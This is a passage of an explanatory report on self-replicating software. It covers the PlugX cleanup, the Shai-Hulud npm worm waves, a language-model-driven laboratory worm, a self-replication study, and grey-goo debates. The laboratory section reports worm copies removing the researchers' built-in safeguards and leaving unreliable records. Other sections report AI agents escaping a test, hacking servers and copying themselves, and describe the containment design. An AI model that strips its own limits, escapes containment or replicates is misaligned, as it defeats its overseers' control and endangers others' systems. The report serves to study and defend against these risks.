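The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation after Sekoia's discovery, and the cyber unit of the Gendarmerie, a French national police force, ran the operation with Sekoia in 2024. Security Affairs reports that the botnet included thousands of machines in France and that Europol, the EU's police agency, passed the solution to partner countries.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that, of the countries that responded to Sekoia's call, 34 asked for records of infected machines on their networks, 22 expressed interest in deleting the malware, and ten did so, mostly with the simple delete command. The server sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses.

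The server sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses, almost 11 per address, although one should be enough for each machine. Some addresses probably had many infected machines behind them. Others may have belonged to machines that caught the worm again from a USB drive, contacted the server again and received the same command. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations, so neither total is a count of cleaned machines.

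In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with court approval, had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) cites an FBI figure of at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, when Sekoia took it over. The post credits French intelligence agencies with finding the deletion method, but Sekoia's slides describe how its researchers worked it out.

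The FBI probably reached more than 9 percent of the infected machines. The 45,000 addresses accumulated over more than a year, and many could have belonged to the same machines at different times. The published figures are not enough to calculate the true share.

### What deletion could not reach

A delete command works only on a machine that contacts its command server. It could not reach the isolated networks that the USB variant was made for, or computers that were switched off for the whole three months. Machines in countries that declined to take part stayed infected unless someone cleaned them by hand. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that had belonged to the Conficker Working Group, helped with this by telling network owners about infected machines, according to Senki's *PlugX Infections*.

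USB drives were the most serious gap. The cleaning program could clean only drives that were plugged in when it ran, and most countries used the simple command, which did not clean drives at all. Suppose an office has ten infected computers and one infected drive in a drawer. The command cleans all ten computers. If someone opens the drive during the three months, the newly infected computer contacts the server and soon receives the command, though it may already have infected another drive. If someone opens it a week after the three months end, the computer is infected again and no command arrives to remove the worm.

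Deleting PlugX also left the number of vulnerable computers unchanged. The worm relied on people opening a drive, so there was no single flaw to patch, and a cleaned computer could be reinfected as easily as before. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way it spread made the worm "nearly unstoppable". They also knew of three other server addresses that copies of the worm used, but could not say what had happened to them.

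### Consent

Remote deletion avoids some of the objections to helpful worms such as Welchia. Sekoia sent the delete command only to machines that had contacted the server, and could have stopped at any time if the command had caused trouble. The command did not spread from those machines to others. It also installed no new software, which made it easier to defend than the cleaning program under the kind of law Joffe had complained about.

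The removal still changed people's computers without asking them. The argument for doing it anyway is that little else worked. Owners of long-infected machines had often missed or ignored warnings, as the providers in the Conficker study found, and anyone who gained control of the server could have used those machines to attack others. It is also hard to imagine an owner refusing to have a spying program removed, at least if the removal broke nothing.

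That last condition is why the decision belonged with courts and public authorities. A company that cleans a hospital's computer without permission may not know what else the computer does, and nobody can hold the company to account the way a court can hold the police to account. Leaving the decision to public bodies delayed the cleanup and made its coverage uneven. Sekoia had the address in September 2023, but the deletions came in 2024. In the meantime, tens of thousands of machines contacted the server every day, and it could have removed the worm with one reply.

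## Shai-Hulud: a worm in a software registry with one owner

Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm, a public registry where programmers share JavaScript code. It steals their publishing credentials and uses them to put copies of itself into their software. It first appeared in September 2025, and new versions followed in November and repeatedly in 2026. Cleaning up PlugX required the consent of one government after another, but npm has a single owner, the code-hosting company GitHub, which acquired it in 2020. GitHub can delete any infected package and cancel the credentials used to publish it, and it cut the major waves short, usually within hours or days. But people kept releasing altered versions, and in May 2026 somebody published the worm's source code.

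### How a package carries the worm

A package is a piece of code that programmers build into their own software. Most packages rely on others, so installing one usually installs many more. A package can also include a script that runs automatically during installation.

Shai-Hulud runs from such a script. It searches the machine for passwords, keys and tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program log in without a person. If it finds an npm token, it looks up which packages the token's owner can publish, adds itself to them and publishes them as new versions. Other people's projects install these as ordinary updates, and the worm runs again on their machines.

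The worm's hosts are therefore programmers' computers and the servers that automatically build and publish software. It steals secrets from all of them, but it can spread through npm only from those with a usable publishing credential.

Shai-Hulud partly fits Spafford's definition of a virus, since it adds itself to other people's packages. But it runs whether or not anybody uses the package's own code, which it can leave unchanged. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) compared an infected package from August 2026 with the previous release and found the compiled library code identical.

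### September 2025

The first infected package appeared on 14 September, and two days later Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187. The worm posted the credentials it stole in public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. It used each npm token to infect up to 20 packages, choosing the most popular ones.

According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub learned of the worm on the day it appeared. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. GitHub's filter covered every upload to npm, unlike the partly deployed filters simulated in *Internet Quarantine*, because every package has to pass through the registry. However, the filter could recognise only copies of the worm that resembled known ones.

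By 16 September, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido had seen no newly infected packages for about six hours, but he warned that one accidental infection could restart the spread. GitHub wrote that the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" if GitHub and the maintainers had not acted quickly. The removals probably ended the first wave, but the attacks continued.

### November 2025

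The second version spread over the weekend of 21 to 23 November. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories in under 24 hours. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* reports 640 packages and cites estimates of 25,000 and 27,000 repositories from different security firms.

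This version ran earlier in the installation and erased the user's files if it found no credentials to use. It could also infect up to 100 of each victim's packages instead of 20. Like Stuxnet's counter on USB drives, the old limit had never restricted the total number of infections.

Raising the limit gave GitHub less time to respond. Suppose that each stolen token infects *k* packages, that each package reaches a new token at a rate of λ per hour, and that npm deletes it after *T* hours. One token then leads to *k*λ*T* more, and the outbreak shrinks only if

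*T* < 1/(*k*λ)

If a package reaches a new token once every 100 hours on average, npm has five hours to delete it when *k* is 20, but only one hour when *k* is 100. Few programmers maintain 100 packages, so the real difference was smaller, though companies that publish many packages from one account come close to that number.

### April and May 2026

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the next waves to a group called TeamPCP. On 22 April a malicious package posed as a tool for the Bitwarden password manager. A week later the worm appeared in four packages for SAP's business software, in a version that became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The two attacks shared enough unusual code to suggest that they had the same authors or used the same toolkit.

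Earlier waves had started with stolen credentials. On 11 May the attackers instead got the automated release system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript packages, to run their code. It published 84 infected versions in six minutes. By the end of the day the worm had spread to 169 packages from many organisations.

The TanStack releases also carried valid provenance, a signed record of which system built a package and from what source. The record was accurate because TanStack's own system had built the releases. Provenance can show that a package came from the right place, but not that an authorized person approved its contents.

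On 19 May attackers took over one maintainer's account and published infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes two limits built into the May worm. It quit if another copy was already running on the machine or if the system language was Russian. Neither limit restricted how many packages a copy could infect.

### The source code and its reuse

On the evening of 12 May, the worm's source code appeared in public repositories on GitHub. According to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP said they were "open sourcing the carnage" and invited others to modify the code. The repositories soon came down, but removing them did not affect copies people had already downloaded. Akamai could not confirm that the code was identical to that of the worm that had hit TanStack.

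Imitation began before the code was published. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a "Shai-Hulud-like" worm in at least 19 packages in February. The published code made imitation easier and the waves harder to attribute. On 1 June, a version called Miasma appeared in at least 32 of Red Hat's packages. Unit 42 traces it to the published code but cannot tell whether TeamPCP or someone else released it.

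The largest wave after the release was ChainDrop, on 4 August. Attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library, and released 11 infected packages through his projects' own publishing systems. The worm then infected 433 more in under four hours. Likhith calls it a heavily altered descendant of the November version, while TechRadar places it among the variants that followed the May release. Both could be right, since the published code belongs to the same family. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, who saw nothing new in the worm's methods.

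### Packages, versions and machines

Published counts of these waves often differ because they use different units.

| Wave | Packages | Infected versions | Repositories with stolen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 187 at first count | Over 700 | Not given |
| November 2025 | Almost 500 to about 640 | Not given | 25,000 to 27,000 |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 | 373 | Not given |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | 639 | Over 2,500 |
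| 1 June 2026 | At least 32 | Not given | Not given |
| 4 August 2026 | 434 to 444 | 1,381 to 2,212 | Not given |

ChainDrop republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so it infected far more versions than packages. TechRadar's headline figure of 1,300 "packages" is a count of versions, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly reports. TechRadar also reports 868 packages with 1,381 infected versions. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives the same number of versions but 434 packages, exactly half as many, so somebody probably counted each package twice to get 868.

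Two figures from 2025 have similar problems. GitHub's figure of "500+" packages for September may be more recent than the count of 187, or it may count versions. In November a security firm reportedly saw 1,000 new packages every half hour. That is impossible if the whole wave infected about 640 packages, so the firm probably meant repositories.

The number of infected packages is also a poor measure of how many credentials the worm stole. Of the 433 packages that ChainDrop infected on its own, 385 belonged to six groups of related packages. A few tokens with access to many packages could account for most of the total.

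The number of repositories is a better but still rough guide to the number of infected machines. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) quotes the security firm StepSecurity, which called the 2,500 repositories of 19 May a lower bound on the number of environments that had lost credentials. That follows only if no environment produced more than one repository, and StepSecurity says each stolen GitHub token produced "at least one". But the worm created repositories only when it could not send the data elsewhere, so many infected machines may have produced none.

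The "two billion monthly installs" in reports on ChainDrop measure the packages' normal popularity. People usually download keyv about 154 million times a week, and the infected version was the default for about 100 minutes, or 1 percent of a week. At the usual rate, people would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in those 100 minutes, and many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

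### GitHub's new rules

In September 2025 GitHub announced that it would restrict publishing to three methods: a person could use a second login factor, a program could use a token that expired after seven days, or a project could use "trusted publishing". In trusted publishing, npm gives a project's release system a credential that lasts only minutes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack* notes that GitHub set no specific dates for the changes. The November wave came a few weeks before npm was due to cancel its oldest type of token. Eriksen thought the new rules would have limited the wave significantly.

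In September, Nicholas Weaver, the Berkeley worm researcher, had asked npm for a stricter rule that would require a person's explicit consent to every publication, confirmed by a second factor that phishing could not capture. ChainDrop supports his argument. According to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), the worm could spread through stolen npm tokens only if they were exempt from the second-factor check. Its first 11 packages had gone out through trusted publishing, which protects against stolen tokens but not against someone who controls the project's release system.

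By then npm offered a version of what Weaver wanted. Since May 2026 maintainers had been able to hold each new release until a person approved it with a second factor. But it was optional, and it slows down projects that have automated their releases. GitHub lists several other changes from the summer of 2026:

- Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code.
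- Version 12 of the npm program turns off installation scripts unless the user approves them.
- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

The three-day wait is a good defense against this worm because security firms scan new releases and often find infected ones within minutes. Most of the infected versions in the August wave would have been gone before the wait ended. But the wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't protect someone who installs the newest version directly.

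Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified a project's repository by name, so if the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish the package. GitHub confirmed the flaw on 9 June and announced a change on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

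### Tokens that were dangerous to cancel

Cancelling a stolen token stops the worm from using it. But from 11 May 2026, the worm left a program on the infected machine to check every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If it didn't, the program erased the user's files. The program shut down after 24 hours.

ChainDrop had a similar trap. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called cancelling the token "the one thing you should not do first". The owner had to remove the monitoring program before cancelling anything, and meanwhile the attackers could keep using the token. GitHub could cancel a token itself but could not remove the program from the owner's computer.

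### Surviving copies and new releases

On 4 August npm began removing infected packages 64 minutes after the first one appeared. By 18:10 UTC all 11 original packages were back to safe versions, though npm still offered infected versions of at least two other packages. By contrast, Conficker, which no single company could delete, had lasted for years.

Removing packages does not clean the machines that installed them. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* explains that the May worm left files in the settings of programming tools that could restart it after the user deleted the package. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can also save some stolen credentials and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

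The main waves were still mostly new releases rather than old copies spreading again. People had to write new code for the November, April, May and August versions, and investigators traced several of them to new break-ins. GitHub had largely contained the earlier versions, but that gave it little protection against the next one.

A small outbreak in September 2026 is harder to classify. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four packages carrying exactly the same malicious file as the 19 May wave appeared within an hour, 111 days after that wave. By then npm was holding every new package for 5 to 15 minutes to scan it for malware, but the scan missed the file, which security firms had been able to recognise since May.

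Eriksen called this a "reactivation". The identical file could have come from a copy that had survived on a neglected machine, or from somebody who had saved the old file and published it again. An imitator seems the least likely explanation, because an imitator would normally have the stolen data sent to a new address, and Aikido still advised people to watch for the one used in May.

Researchers found two more cases the next month. On 8 October they found a worm resembling ChainDrop in a package from the cloud company Tensorlake, about 11 minutes after its publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). npm removed it, and a clean version soon followed. Another npm worm, testmetest, went unnoticed for longer. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that researchers first found its packages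 in the second half of October and thought it had reached only the attackers' own accounts. The security firm JFrog then found it in 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with signs of activity since July. GitHub's code search had not indexed the infected files because they were too large.

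## A laboratory worm driven by a language model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that produces its own attacks, whereas people had to write new code for each major version of Shai-Hulud. The worm uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can plan and write code, to work out how to break into each host. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. It took over an average of 23 machines in a week and did not escape the test network.

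### Why one patch would not stop it

Earlier worms that broke into machines used a fixed set of methods. The Morris worm had four and Conficker's second variant had three, and neither could infect a host that blocked all of its methods. The Toronto worm examines each host, identifies possible weaknesses and writes an attack for them. If the attack fails, it tries another. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, says that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have. Patches cannot remove some of these weaknesses, such as reused passwords, because they are not software bugs.

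Suppose owners close any given weakness on 90 percent of hosts. A worm that depends on one weakness can then infect the other 10 percent. If every host started with five independent weaknesses and the worm can use any of them, a host is safe only if its owner has closed all five. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves 41 percent of hosts vulnerable.

Patching would still protect many machines. The researchers had planted known kinds of weaknesses, so the worm did not need to discover a previously unknown flaw.

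The worm could, however, use flaws that became public after its model was trained. On three additional hosts, the researchers planted flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm public documents about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. For two of the flaws, the documents included instructions for using them, so this was mainly a test of applying published knowledge. Even so, a worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would leave owners far less time to install a patch than the six months Slammer's victims had.

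### Fifteen runs of seven days

The test network imitated a company network, with servers, office computers and smaller connected devices running Linux or Windows. Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm on one machine and continued for seven days without human help.

| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Hosts taken over | 23.1 |
| Hosts on which a new copy started | 20.4 |
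| Generations of copies | 5.1 (at most 7) |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but it took over 23.1 of 33 hosts, which is 70 percent. Their figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found. They used all 33 hosts to calculate the share that received a copy, 61.8 percent, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats 73.8 percent as the share of the network.

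Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a host succeeded. In most failures, the model chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in writing it. Other copies of the worm could then try the same host. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94 percent. Yet the worm failed to take over about ten hosts during the whole week, which suggests that some hosts were much harder to take over than others.

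The worm spread far more slowly than its predecessors. It took about five days to reach half the network, doubling four times, or once every 30 hours on average. Slammer's infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Reasoning took up most of the time because each host required hundreds of requests to the model.

Growth was also roughly linear at first, not exponential as the growth equation predicts. This may be because all 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models, which limited each run to about ten requests at a time, however many copies it had. Extra copies would then have added little to the rate of new infections, as with the first version of Code Red.

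### Where the model ran

The worm uses a language model that anyone can download and that can run on a single GPU. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install the model on captured machines with a suitable GPU and to let copies on weaker machines send their requests there, so no AI company could stop the worm by cutting off its service. They also argue that disabling any one machine would not stop it.

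The 15 runs did not test this independence. The model ran on the researchers' own servers, and every copy sent its requests back through earlier copies to the starting machine, which passed them to the model. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left all the copies without a model.

The researchers tested the missing step separately on the five hosts meant to have GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts that started with full access to a host, the worm installed a working model and launched a copy that used it. Launching a copy that relied on a model elsewhere worked in 30 of 32 attempts. These results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but no run combined breaking in, installing the model and spreading from there.

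### Copies that removed their own limits

Although nobody had told the worm to do so, copies sometimes altered their own code, including safeguards that the researchers had built into it.

Built-in limits in earlier worms failed because their authors made mistakes, because hosts had wrong clocks, or because someone edited the worm, as happened with WannaCry. A worm that can edit itself might lose even a limit that its author wrote correctly and tested. This could happen without any wish to escape, because removing a limit that blocks a step in the assigned task can become part of the task.

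A limit of this kind can also look reliable in a small test. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing the limit. The chance that at least one copy does so is 2 percent among 20 copies, 63 percent among 1,000, and over 99 percent among 5,000. If a copy removes the limit and passes on the change, its descendants can keep spreading where other copies would stop.

Because of the alterations, the researchers also could not trust the worm's own records. They checked each host from outside for signs of a takeover and a running copy, and counted only results that both the records and these checks supported.

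### Enforcement from where the worm cannot reach

Guan and colleagues concluded that containment must be enforced from a place the worm cannot reach, which rules out safeguards on a machine it fully controls. They therefore ran each host as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and put the controls in the system that runs the virtual machines.

That system blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it. When the worm tried to download software, it received files that the researchers had saved in advance, so it appeared to have an Internet connection. The researchers also blocked their own servers from making outside connections. A monitoring program checked the rules continuously and restored any that failed.

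Each copy needed a permit from the underlying system before it could start, which was meant to prevent someone from accidentally running the worm on an ordinary computer. The researchers did not count this as protection against an attacker, who could remove the requirement from the code.

No copy escaped, according to the paper. A later review found a minor gap that might have let a virtual machine send one-way messages to a few of the laboratory's own services, but not to the Internet. Containment also depended on the worm not breaking out of its virtual machines, which the researchers do not claim were as well protected as those of large cloud companies. They recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science. An incident in July, the following month, supports this advice. AI programs running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test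 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report.

Unlike the emergency stop at Xerox PARC, outer isolation does not depend on the copies responding to a command, but it does require control of the systems they run on. After a release, most of those systems belong to other people, so defenders have to rely largely on controls in the network between them.

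The test network had no internal barriers, so every host could reach every other. Dividing a network into separate parts limits the targets a copy can reach, however it changes its own code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with two classes of AI systems that can infect each other. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, but together they make it grow by a factor of 1.092 per round. Isolation imposed from outside and controls on what persists in the systems reduce the factor to 0.381, and the spread dies out.

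A simpler case works the same way. If each copy leads to 0.6 new copies in its own class and 0.5 in the other, the total is 1.1 and the number of copies grows. Cutting the connection between the classes leaves 0.6, so the number shrinks. Matsuoka's numbers are also invented, so they show why isolation can work but not how well it would work against a real worm.

### How much easier the test was than a real network

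Every host in the experiment had at least one planted weakness. There was no antivirus software, active firewall or other defence, and nobody responded to the attack. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few vulnerable hosts among many secure ones, or survive people trying to remove it.

A lower density of vulnerable hosts could by itself slow the worm considerably. If only one host in ten were vulnerable, and the worm spent as long on each of the others as on a vulnerable one, it would take about 50 days instead of five to reach half the vulnerable hosts.

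Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are "messy", and that their inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make spreading harder than in a demonstration. He regards AI worms as a development of familiar risks. Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, thinks such a worm could exploit these same old systems, as well as exceptions to the rules. Both may be right. An adaptive worm could revise its attack when an unusual configuration would defeat a fixed one, but such configurations also give a small, error-prone model more chances to make mistakes.

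The researchers built the worm without concealment to limit the danger of their work, and it left regular traces that defenders could look for. They expect that an attacker could add concealment, which is reasonable but untested. For now, a worm that takes days to spread gives people time to notice it and disconnect machines.

Outsiders cannot yet fully check the results because the researchers withheld the model's name and much of the design, though they plan to give vetted researchers access. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Mogensen (2026) reported on it in June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. She quotes David Lie, who called it a "wake-up call". His opinion is not fully independent, since he also works at the University of Toronto and the researchers thank him in the paper for his feedback.

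### A model that copied itself

In May 2026, a month before the Toronto paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reported that a language model could break into a server and install a complete copy of itself. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful of the freely available models tested, did so in 16 of 48 runs, not counting 11 in which it refused the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs, again excluding refusals, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own files.

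In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes and required no human help after the start. A single chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The conditions were easier than in Toronto. Each target had one simple planted flaw, no defences and a suitable GPU, and the researchers had told the model which machine to attack.

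Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that large models could spread this way unnoticed, because copying them would mean moving hundreds of gigabytes across monitored networks. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of Slammer's single packet. Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine where people run AI models. The objection is weaker for the Toronto design because most hosts would not need a copy of the model.

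### Outside the laboratory

No worm of this kind seems to have been reported in the wild by mid-November 2026, though attackers were already using some of the same abilities.

The nearest case is an attack program that Symantec caught with a decoy in the summer of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), it was designed to use other people's AI models and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including reinfecting machines. But the decoy did not run the program's tools, so Symantec captured its instructions without seeing it spread. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says that it recruited other AI systems, but notes that Symantec gave no number of victims. Recruiting those systems would not in itself be replication, because the program can use a model on someone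 else's machine without copying itself there.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an operation that turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them with no person involved. It ran from a server the attackers had set up, and Google's reported findings do not include self-copying.

Anthropic's researchers warned in October that small models might be only months away from spreading like a worm through cheap household devices. They based their estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. ETV Bharat reports that the researchers expect each copy to take days. Even so, if the number of infected devices doubled every three days, starting from one device, it would pass two million in about nine weeks. The researchers called their estimate rough, since it relied on one type of device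 and one past botnet, and nobody had independently verified it.

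## How far worms are evidence about other self-replicating machines

Nobody has built a machine that gathers raw materials in the open and makes complete copies of itself. People who worry about such machines mainly imagine nanorobots too small to see, which would build their copies atom by atom, and space probes that would travel from star to star and copy themselves at each stop. They often argue from replicators that do exist, and computer worms are among the few artificial ones.

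### From networks to matter

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had worked on the Berkeley version of Unix, the system that the Morris worm attacked. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) described sending and receiving messages in a network as an opportunity for out-of-control replication. Robots, engineered organisms and nanorobots can also copy themselves, and he contrasted them with a bomb, which explodes only once. He thought the worst result on a network was a disabled machine or a failed service, but that runaway copies of these robots and organisms would damage the physical world.

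Worms are evidence for Joy's claim that artificial replicators can get out of control, but not for his claim about the scale of the damage. He took that second claim largely from *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days, which became known as the grey goo problem.

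A narrower argument from worms is about the people who release them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took the large number of viruses and worms as evidence that some people cannot resist creating and releasing a replicator. The center ruled out accidental grey goo but worried about blackmailers, and about hobbyists releasing many modified versions. The altered copies of Shai-Hulud that followed the publication of its code fit the worry about modified versions well.

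This is the better-supported argument, because the same kinds of people would be around to misuse either technology. But anyone with a computer can release a worm, and nobody knows whether nanorobots would ever be as easy to make. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough, without large facilities or rare materials, while the center expected grey goo to take substantial engineering.

The warning about space probes came out of a dispute over extraterrestrial life. In the early 1980s the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would send out self-copying probes. According to daviddarling.info, he estimated that they would fill the Galaxy within 300 million years, and concluded from their absence here that humans are its only intelligent species. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that a prudent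 civilization would not build such probes, because runaway copies could consume the Galaxy's resources. They based their argument on the mathematics of exponential growth, not on Internet worms, the first of which escaped five years later. Ellery writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that neither side clearly won the dispute.

### Factories that need supplies and instructions

Drexler himself later helped make the case against expecting grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need machines that copy themselves unaided. A nanofactory could make products, including parts for more factories, so production could still grow exponentially. But it could not move about, live off natural materials or change through small mutations.

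The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed what grey goo would need in one tiny package:

- a way to move through the environment;
- a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them;
- a metabolism that breaks down whatever it finds into simple ingredients;
- the means to build those ingredients into a copy.

A nanofactory needs the last of these, but its tiny fabricators stop working when someone unplugs or removes them. A programming error could not supply the other abilities, because somebody would have to design and combine them. Phoenix and Drexler thought that this would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They considered nanotechnology weapons a greater danger.

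Other designs allow self-copying but make it depend on something that people control. In the "broadcast architecture", machines wait for instructions from an outside transmitter. In the "vitamin architecture", they need an ingredient that does not occur in nature. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend both methods as well as programmed termination dates.

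The history of worms gives reason to trust some of these methods more than others. A termination date has the same weaknesses as a worm's expiry date. Requiring a broadcast signal is safer than WannaCry's stop switch, because the machines would stop if no signal arrived. The lack of a necessary ingredient is even harder to get around, because a machine cannot build a copy without it, whatever its program.

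Freitas and Merkle concede that a safe design does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one. They therefore want a ban on the most dangerous replicators and lighter regulation of the rest.

Phoenix and Drexler's case is also much stronger against grey goo than against self-copying probes. A probe sent to another star has to move, use whatever it finds and copy itself without supplies from home, all abilities that Phoenix and Drexler leave out of a nanofactory. Replicators closer to Earth could still depend on people for some things. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a plan for self-copying machines to build on the Moon, includes two kill switches, one of which relies on materials such as tungsten and selenium at the lunar south pole.

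### How fast grey goo could grow

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out what physics would allow if somebody did build a nanorobot that ate living things. He put the smallest plausible one at about 70 million atoms, with a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and a copying time τ of about 100 seconds. With no other limits, the total mass would grow as

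*M*(*t*) = *M*(0)e^(*t*/τ)

The carbon in all living things would be enough to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of nanorobots. A population that started from one nanorobot would reach that mass after τ ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Travel time would slow this down, since nanorobots drifting at 10 metres a second, about wind speed, would take roughly 30 days to cover the Earth from one release site. An attacker could cut that to six hours by using 10,000 evenly spaced sites, so distance mainly protects against accidental releases.

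Heat is the stricter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of nanorobots would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth can lose extra heat to space only by getting warmer. If the nanorobots worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all living things. Even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

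The heat limit would apply much earlier in an outbreak than the bandwidth shortage that slowed Slammer. Freitas calculated that if nanorobots kept the Earth's average temperature at or below 27°C, their growth would slow when they had consumed only 0.001 percent of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

These results depend on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, and at that level the last doubling could take under 20 minutes without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and thought such efficiency especially unlikely in a machine that had to digest every kind of living thing.

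His airborne case leaves much less time. Nanorobots made from the gases of the air and powered by sunlight could block 1 percent of the light after 1.85 days, which is when he expected instruments to notice them. They could block all of it about 3.5 hours later. Growth would then stop being exponential because the nanorobots would shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

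Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every case he examined early enough for a defence. In the airborne case, the defence would have to be ready beforehand. He proposed a fleet of other nanorobots that would sweep the air with fine nets. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark before the sweep finished unless detection came much earlier.

Joy thought that a nanotechnological shield, which Drexler had also proposed, could attack living things, much as an immune system can attack the body. Welchia is a small example of what he feared, because it did more harm to the Navy's network than the worm it was meant to remove. Freitas's cleaning machines would at least not copy themselves, so a fault in them could not multiply.

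### Where worms are a poor guide

Worms run on machines that other people built. Slammer could be so small because every host already had a processor, electricity and a network connection. Freitas's nanorobot would have to carry its own computer and arms and find its own energy. So a graduate student's ability to write a worm in 1988 is weak evidence of how hard it would be to make a physical replicator.

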